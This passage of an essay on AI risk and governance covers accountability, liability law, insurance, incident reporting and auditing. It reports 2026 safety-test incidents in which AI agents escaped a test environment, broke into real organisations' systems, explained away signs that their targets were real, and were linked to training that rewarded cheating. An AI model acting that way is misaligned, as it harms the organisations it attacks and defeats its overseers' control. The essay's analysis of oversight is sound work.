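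Jedlička expects that people who depend on AI for their income may come into open conflict with those it leaves worse off. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity". It could begin before very advanced AI exists, because people act on what they expect to happen. If he is right, society is unlikely to decline smoothly but could well face a violent upheaval.

### Did earlier technologies cause a collapse?

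Electricity, railways and computers all disrupted societies without destroying them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that AI could be different, because earlier machines left people necessary for other work, whereas AI might eventually replace labour, judgement and creativity together. Whether it does depends on what future systems can do and how widely people use them. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, societies will have decades to adjust.

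The historical record is also too short to settle the question. Suppose 20 earlier technologies had been as disruptive as AI, and each had carried a 5% risk of collapse. There would still have been about a 36% chance that none of them caused a collapse (0.95²⁰). So the record is evidence against a very high risk, but it can't rule out a risk of a few per cent, which would still be serious.

A society can avoid collapse and still suffer terrible events. The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation, and Jedlička thinks it plausibly contributed to the conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. That war killed millions and would count as catastrophic on the experts' scale, even though Europe recovered.

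### Can anyone test these scenarios?

A prediction of slow decline is hard to refute if every improvement counts as a temporary recovery. Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a line that zigzags upward over time, and says the zigzags represent local recoveries. The time axis has no units, and she leaves it to other research to locate the critical thresholds, so almost any course of events over the next decade would fit the line.

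Bales replies to a similar worry by comparing his work to NASA's planning for space missions. Engineers list the ways a mission could fail without claiming that any of them will happen. The comparison justifies studying the scenarios, but it doesn't show how probable they are, and nobody can test a society until it breaks, as NASA can with a valve.

Parts of these accounts can be tested, however. In the model above, a society near its limit recovers more slowly from small shocks. At 8 points of harm a year, half the extra damage from a small shock is gone in about three and a half years, compared with about 17 years at 9.9 points. Ecologists look for the same slowing in lakes and other ecosystems that may be close to a sudden change. Researchers could measure how long courts, hospitals or electricity networks take to return to normal after a surge, and whether that time is growing. Steady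 or falling recovery times would count against the claim that AI is wearing institutions down.

Testing the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires other measures, because services might recover quickly even in a country whose citizens were losing influence. These include the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of public revenue that comes from taxing them, and how often governments change policy after strikes or elections. All of these can fall for other reasons, so a decline alone would not show that AI was responsible.

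### Should sudden disasters come first?

Someone who accepts that slow catastrophes are possible might still put sudden ones first. An engineered pandemic or an AI takeover could leave no time for correction, while a gradual process offers many chances to intervene. The expert panel gave its highest probabilities to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks, both of which could cause harm suddenly. When money and attention are limited, this is a good reason to work on sudden dangers first.

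But the chances to intervene in a gradual process help only while institutions can still use them. Bales adds that slow harms could make a sudden disaster more likely. A society that has handed most decisions to AI systems has given them much of the power that a takeover would require, and one that can't agree on basic facts will be slow to recognise the danger. He suggests giving priority to preventing extreme concentrations of power and to protecting people's ability to discuss problems and cooperate on them. Both would help a society through a sudden crisis as well as a slow one.

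## Who can be held responsible when nobody intended the outcome?

Holding people legally responsible for the damage they cause can discourage harm without anyone having to predict a catastrophe. But identifying those people is hard when many each contributed a little, and harder when software whose behavior its makers can't fully predict also helped cause the damage.

### Many hands and learning machines

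The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. When dozens of people shape a government decision, each can plausibly deny responsibility for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming the person at the top, who may not have known, and blaming everyone equally, which treats the clerk who objected like the manager who overruled him. He thought individuals should answer for their own contributions, with allowances for ignorance and pressure. He did not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same. AI developers racing each other also use this excuse.

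Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed. Nissenbaum also criticised people who treat bugs as inevitable or blame the computer, and companies that own software but disclaim liability for it. She favoured strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove carelessness.

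In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what they can control. Someone who builds a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict what it will do, so Matthias thought it unjust to blame her for it. The machine can't be blamed either. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

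Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, found that blame often falls on the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examined the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes more than the design of the automation. She argued that the operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs force. The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she had been watching a video, so she bore some of the responsibility.

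Shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly follow accepted rules, yet together they sustain a system of sweatshops that exploits workers. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young used this example to argue that everyone who takes part in such a structure shares a duty to change it. The duty concerns future action and does not imply guilt. It is greater for people who have more power over the structure or benefit more from it.

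Matthias and Nissenbaum disagree about whether unpredictability excuses the maker of a system. Matthias thinks a maker who couldn't foresee the harm should not answer for it, whereas Nissenbaum favors strict liability, which makes her pay for the harm even if she isn't to blame. Thompson and Young disagree about whether to look for culprits. Young kept ordinary liability for identifiable wrongdoers, but thought that blame in structural cases makes people defensive and distracts them from reform. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who keeps ignoring a duty to act must at some point become guilty, because otherwise ignoring the duty would never have consequences.

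### Who was at fault in the safety tests of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models in safety tests had entered real organisations' systems. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) gives different causes for these incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice until the attack was over. Anthropic's and Meta's models already had internet access because Irregular, a contractor that tests models for leading developers, had run the tests with it switched on by mistake.

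In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the internet access. It said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That wording commits Anthropic to fixing the problem without admitting fault. The wording follows the engineering custom of the blameless postmortem, in which investigators avoid naming culprits so people will tell them what happened.

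In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed more of the failure to the models. It still cited weak operational security, but added that the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also suspected that flawed training exercises, which reward a model for cheating, had contributed.

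Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes one incident to "human oversight". Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for a test without realising that it matched a real web domain. Irregular added that the models had not been told to attack the real domain, and that the site lacked common security practices. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected.

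Outsiders were less forgiving. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in his field would see Anthropic's conduct as "sloppy". He thought an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, people don't ask what to do about the tool (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). Jay Clayton, the head of a new White House task force on AI, told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

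California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab".

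The Anthropic incidents involved many people, including the engineers who chose the name, whoever left the connection open, and the staff on both sides who didn't check it. But Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as testing the connection beforehand or watching the runs live. Because more people were involved, more people could have stopped the harm. By the one-actor test, these incidents were mostly not structural.

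They also count against a broad reading of Matthias's gap. Nobody could have predicted which run would go wrong. But six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, and at that rate the chance of completing all the runs without an incident would be about 0.25% (e⁻⁶). Anthropic didn't know the rate beforehand, but a company that runs dangerous tests on this scale can expect rare behaviour to turn up somewhere and can prepare for it without being able to predict the details.

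Elish's pattern did not appear either, since officials blamed companies rather than individual engineers. This may be partly because nobody was watching the agents when they went wrong. As agents run unattended more often, the nearest party that people can blame may be a contractor.

Some of the pressure was still structural. Irregular writes that clients usually want thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Because several developers relied on the same contractor, one faulty test affected more than one of them.

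### What followed

The FTC is investigating whether companies across the AI industry broke the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express, so the attack can't have prompted it. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but by early November it had taken no formal action against either company (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026)). The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this ban, but it can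 seek orders requiring the company to change its behavior.

California's suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, which is a harm that affects a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million users as a violation by each defendant, the total would be $5 billion. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

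### Can the people who are harmed sue?

In a negligence claim, the injured party has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. If a model breaks into an organisation's systems during a test, the organisation has a good chance of proving both, because it can identify the developer and the contractor and demand their records. The threat of such claims gives both companies a reason to check their tests.

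Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, which outsiders can rarely observe. US courts apply it to defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but someone who loses a job to AI or pays a higher price because of pricing software can't claim compensation under it.

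Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT tests several of these theories, with claims that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Thompson does not think being in charge is enough to make someone responsible, so he would presumably ask what Altman himself knew and did.

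Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that each year on prevention.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. In an invented example, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. The same weakness also creates a 1% chance of a $10 million accident. If the court adds $10 billion in damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's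 expected punitive damages are 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. This gives the developer a reason to guard against the disaster, because it would owe the damages after the smaller accident, when it could still pay.

Such damages could apply to the attack on Hugging Face. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Experts and forecasters disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so damages would vary just as widely. US courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. Weil's scheme may not cover a harm that builds up slowly, because the scheme requires an accident that a court can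 link to the larger risk.

### Insurance without a record of losses

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. This would make more money available to victims, up to the policy limit, and give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past accidents, but nobody has such a record for AI disasters. If insurers had watched 20 developers for a year without a disaster, they could rule out a yearly risk above about 14% per developer with 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). The fair yearly premium for a $10 billion policy could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $1.4 billion.

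Insurance can still be possible when data is missing. In 1957, when nuclear power was new, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators of large reactors buy as much cover as private insurers would offer, which was $60 million at the time. The government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Operators got insurance, but taxpayers and potential victims carried most of the risk.

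Some insurers are instead moving to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one model's mistake. Insurers rely on most losses happening separately, so monoculture threatens them as it threatens the ten banks that share one model.

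If insurers exclude AI from their policies, the firms that use it may become more cautious, since they would have to pay for its mistakes themselves. But liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it doesn't cover harms for which the law holds nobody liable.

### What developers have to report

A victim can't sue over an intrusion that it never notices. Incident reporting avoids this problem by requiring the developer to tell the authorities.

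| Law | Applies from | Deadline for a developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the voluntary code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 losses of control that California cites may therefore have fallen outside the state's reporting law. California says it learned the number from OpenAI during its investigation.

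The federal position is unclear. On 9 October the White House task force announced that AI companies had to disclose and repair security incidents, but it specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. About a week later, MeriTalk wrote that the task force was still considering making reporting mandatory. The task force warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Without a known penalty, companies have little idea what would happen if they failed to report an incident.

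Reporting duties mainly change how developers handle incidents they already know about. The deadline usually starts when the company discovers the problem, and in the Medicare portal case most of the delay came before discovery. A developer that monitors its agents less closely will have less to report, unless the law also requires monitoring or third parties audit the developer.

Slow harms mostly fall outside SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a "single incident". An accumulative catastrophe may have no particular day from which a legal deadline could run.

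### Employees who speak up

Staff often know about a problem before any authority does. Anthropic disclosed in August that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training exercises, so the exercises stayed in use longer. An outsider could hardly have found this out. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

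SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. This protection would not cover an engineer at a contractor such as Irregular, though other employment laws might. The EU's broader whistleblower law also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

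These rules change how managers behave, because they can no longer count on silence. But the rules help only when somebody inside a company has something to reveal, such as a failed test that the company hid. An employee can't expose the combined effect of a thousand companies' products, because her employer's files don't contain it, and each company may be obeying the law.

### When the harm is a sum of lawful acts

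Suppose 100,000 firms each use AI in a reasonable way, and together they cost 10 million people €1 billion a year, or €100 each. One firm's share of each person's loss is a tenth of a cent. If that firm had not used AI, the person would still have lost €99.999. She can't show that any particular firm caused her loss, and a tenth of a cent is too little to sue over.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had become ill because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to claim from manufacturers in proportion to market share. But all the manufacturers had sold the same allegedly defective drug. The ruling dealt with uncertainty about which wrongdoer had caused the harm, so it doesn't help when nobody did wrong.

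A Peruvian farmer sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial flood. RWE was responsible for roughly 0.4% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. In 2025, after more than nine years of litigation, a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share even if its emissions were lawful, but it dismissed the claim because the flood risk to his house was too low. A similar argument might one day make a few large AI developers liable, but it would not work against 100,000 small users.

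Liability, insurance, reporting and whistleblower protection therefore work best when someone can trace a harm to an actor, as in the 2026 testing incidents, and less well when many lawful acts combine to cause it. If AI-written appeals flood a benefits office, a person who waits an extra year for a decision is harmed, but the other applicants had a right to appeal. Young would say that the applicants, the chatbot's developer and the government all share a duty to fix the system, and that the government and the developer bear more of that duty because they have more power. A court can't enforce a duty that general, so a legislature would first have to turn it into specific obligations.

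## How could oversight be made faster and better informed?

Specific obligations work only if officials can check compliance and revise the requirements as AI changes. Regulators could use AI to notice problems sooner, write rules that adjust without a new law, let private firms carry out inspections, or collect data on how people use AI after its release. Governments could also strengthen defences and public services before a dangerous capability becomes common.

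### Regulators that use AI themselves

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handles about a billion rows of data a day, far more than its staff can read. Its chief executive said in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with one another. In July, a review led by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, recommended a supervisory model built around AI agents (Lewis Silkin, *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change*, 2026). The FCA indicated at the launch that it expects to move towards such a model (Deloitte, *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*).

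These plans would shorten the time before anyone notices a problem, but market abuse is hard to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose 100 trades in a million are abusive, and an AI tool flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 abusive trades and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct. Staff may start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly.

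An agency that acts on such alerts without checking them can do serious damage. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of its automatic decisions and found 93% wrong. When an employee had also been involved, the error rate was still 44%. The FCA plans to keep people in charge of its decisions (Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*), but Michigan's experience suggests that this is not enough unless those people have time to check the evidence.

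A regulator can also come to depend on companies whose conduct it has to examine. The FCA runs a test environment for financial firms with Nvidia, and Google is due to join. Neither company will necessarily supply the FCA's supervisory tools, but few others could. MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026) reported that the Mills Review warned that AI could concentrate markets.

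If a bank and its supervisor use the same model, the supervisor will probably miss many of the bank's errors, because models tend to accept wrong answers they would also have given. Using a different model would help somewhat. Staff could also check a random sample of the cases the AI did not flag to estimate how much it misses.

### Rules that adjust without a new law

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product on a limited scale while a regulator watches, sometimes with certain rules waived. It eases Collingridge's dilemma, since officials learn about a technology while they can still change its course. The FCA opened its first sandbox in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms that entered it then raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not. This doesn't show that the sandbox led the FCA to write better rules.

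Utah provides better evidence on rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024 and chose mental health chatbots as an early topic. By March 2025 the state had a law that restricts how suppliers of these chatbots can use health data and requires them to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. That took eight months, which is fast for a legislature. But sandboxes are a poor source of information about system-level outcomes, because a trial with a few firms can't show what happens when thousands of firms use similar products.

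A duty can also start automatically when a service crosses a threshold that lawmakers set in advance. For example, the Digital Services Act's strictest duties start four months after the Commission designates a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 million users that grew as fast as ChatGPT has recently would have about 55 million four months later. If lawmakers started work only when the service reached 45 million users and took three years, it would have about 260 million by the time they finished. Setting the threshold in advance saves this time, but lawmakers have to choose the duty before they know what the technology will do.

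They also have to choose what to measure. Computing power used in training is easy to count, but *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can become more capable after training. Users can give it more computing power for each answer, build better software around it, or combine it with restricted data or equipment. In one of the paper's examples, a small model from Alibaba performed as well as larger reasoning models when it used extra computing power to combine many attempts at an answer. Illinois's new AI law, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards that total, but not the computing power that customers use.

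A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely but be easier to manipulate, because a developer that wants a low score can test half-heartedly. Volkswagen did worse when it programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, which regulators took years to discover. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which at least makes the required effort explicit.

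Thresholds based on use have problems too, because companies can stay just below them or dispute how users are counted. Many French firms stop growing at 49 employees because extra duties begin at 50. The online retailer Zalando argued that only about 31 million of its 83 million monthly users counted under the Digital Services Act, because it sold many of the goods on its site itself, but the EU's General Court rejected the argument in 2025. A law that combined several measures would be harder to evade, but also harder to apply.

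Review clauses require officials to reconsider a rule at set intervals. From 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency has to report every year on AI safety and recommend any changes to the law, but the legislature still has to adopt them. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the computing threshold itself without new legislation, though it could loosen the rule this way just as quickly as it could tighten it.

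Regulators can sometimes act before the rules change. Rathi gives the example of "buy now, pay later" loans, which took about six years to come under the FCA's supervision. In 2022, long before that supervision began, the FCA used general consumer law to get four lenders to change unclear contract terms.

### Private inspectors under public control

Governments that can't match AI companies' salaries could license private firms to do the technical work of regulation. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered would have to buy one regulator's services. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any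 that failed to achieve the outcomes. Officials would measure results and supervise a handful of regulators, which takes fewer specialists than inspecting every AI company.

Companies might hire the most lenient regulator. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds, using a game-theoretic model, that paying regulators only for catching unsafe conduct would not solve this, because companies adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators look. The paper recommends that governments reward regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. To do this, governments would need to be able to discover what regulators missed.

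No government has tried the full scheme for AI. California considered something similar in an early version of bill SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

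Both ideas are missing from the version that the governor approved on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. It requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. An audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, they must register before selling audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job with that company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted text contains no waiting period.

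Illinois now requires audits, which the laws on frontier developers in California and New York do not (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require audits? | No | No | Yes, every year from January 2028 |
| How does it control auditors? | Optional designation | Compulsory registration from January 2029 | Rules on competence and independence |
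| Can the audited company pay the auditor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first audits in Illinois may therefore take place before either Californian scheme is working. They will cover frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has published a safety framework with the required contents and follows it. But the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and at what level, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

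Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future fees from a developer and has a 50% chance of losing them if it reports a serious failure. Reporting the failure would cost it $10 million on average. Hiding the failure would cost only $5 million on average if a false report had a 5% chance of being exposed and exposure would lose the auditor $100 million in other business. Reporting becomes cheaper than hiding once the chance of exposure exceeds 10%, which the state could achieve by repeating enough of the audits.

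Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for ratings of the mortgage securities they sold and could take their business to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse of house prices caused many of those downgrades, but the agencies had also used models that badly underestimated the risk of such a collapse.

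Accounting firms faced a similar temptation. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to listed companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, though they tend to pick riskier audits. Neither California nor Illinois has set up comparable regular inspections of AI auditors.

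An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better design. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But a government could adopt all the changes together and fund the audits through a levy on developers.

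But measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. Business groups have an interest in delay, but the objection is serious. AI auditors have no standards as well established as the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. Even a perfect audit of one developer would miss harm that arises from the combined use of many companies' products.

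### Monitoring after release

Tests before release tend to miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 3,000 people would have about a 3% chance of including at least one case, while ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 12,000 people harmed this way. This is why drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a medicine.

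Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch software repositories and social media for new ways users have found to make models more capable, and retest their models whenever they find one. They also call for ways to share usage statistics without exposing private conversations. Some developers already publish such statistics. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and several universities used automated tools to classify more than a million conversations by topic.

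When companies publish figures voluntarily, each chooses what to count and when to stop publishing. A legal duty could make all developers use the same categories and report every month. If the number of people asking chatbots for help with benefit appeals doubled in spring, for example, tribunals could prepare for more appeals in the autumn. The figures wouldn't show whether anyone was harmed, so officials would have to compare them with their own records of appeals and delays. Illinois's requirement will be much narrower. Developers will have to provide regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

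Companies may resist even when the law is clear. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many AI systems run on, could also watch for misuse. They could verify customers' identities, scan some activity automatically or look for unusual amounts of computing. Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising together. For example, a company might inspect a customer's records only if a suspicious request coincided with a surge in computing that the customer's known business didn't explain. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether this would be legal, affordable or technically workable. Cloud monitoring would also miss people who download open-weight models, whose parameters are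 public, and run them on their own machines.

Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which might gain from rules that shift attention away from model developers. But Google also runs a large cloud business that would bear some of the new duties, and the paper proposes these measures to supplement rules for developers, not replace them.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

The measures so far try to control AI or learn about its use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that control becomes harder over time, because the cost of building a system with any given capability falls and more people can afford it. Society therefore also has to reduce the damage that a capability does once it is widespread. The paper distinguishes between avoiding harmful use, defending against it when it happens, and limiting the consequences.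 Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, a government could punish attackers, help hospitals repair their software, and keep backup systems so that hospitals can treat patients while their computers are down.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the first developer achieves a capability and ends when almost anyone can obtain it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that models which run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate small models' abilities. But if it is roughly right, a buffer is much shorter than the 40 months that the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force, so governments would have to prepare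 with the powers and budgets they already had.

Some preparations can start before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues cite a US plan to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which helps against bioweapons whether or not the buyer used AI. The UK's AI Security Institute studies how people use AI, including whether autonomous agents could destabilise finance. Public services can set up digital identity checks before a surge in demand overwhelms them.

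A warning helps only those who act on it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack exploited that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the 236 hospital trusts in England, because they had not installed the patch or were running outdated software. The hospitals knew roughly what to do but had not done it in time. More time between the patch and the attack would have helped some of them, but better-funded maintenance would probably have helped more.

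Resilience matters especially for slow harms because it adds to society's capacity for repair. In the invented model of accumulating damage, 11 points of harm a year led to collapse because institutions could repair at most 10. If they increased their capacity by a fifth, they could repair up to 12, and damage would settle at about 36 points. But they would have to increase it before damage passed 64 points, about 30 years into the model.

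Resilience doesn't remove the externality, however, because hospitals and courts would pay to protect themselves from other people's products. And no recovery plan can reverse losses such as deaths in an engineered pandemic.

### Is too much regulation the larger danger?

Extra capacity doesn't help the public if the industry controls how regulators use it, a problem known as regulatory capture. Capture often begins with a need for expertise. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and Rathi told the technology industry, "We need to build it with you." US aviation regulators likewise let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry in 2020 criticised the conflicts of interest in that arrangement. Regulators need engineers'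 advice, but they can also pay for independent experts and publish the advice they receive.

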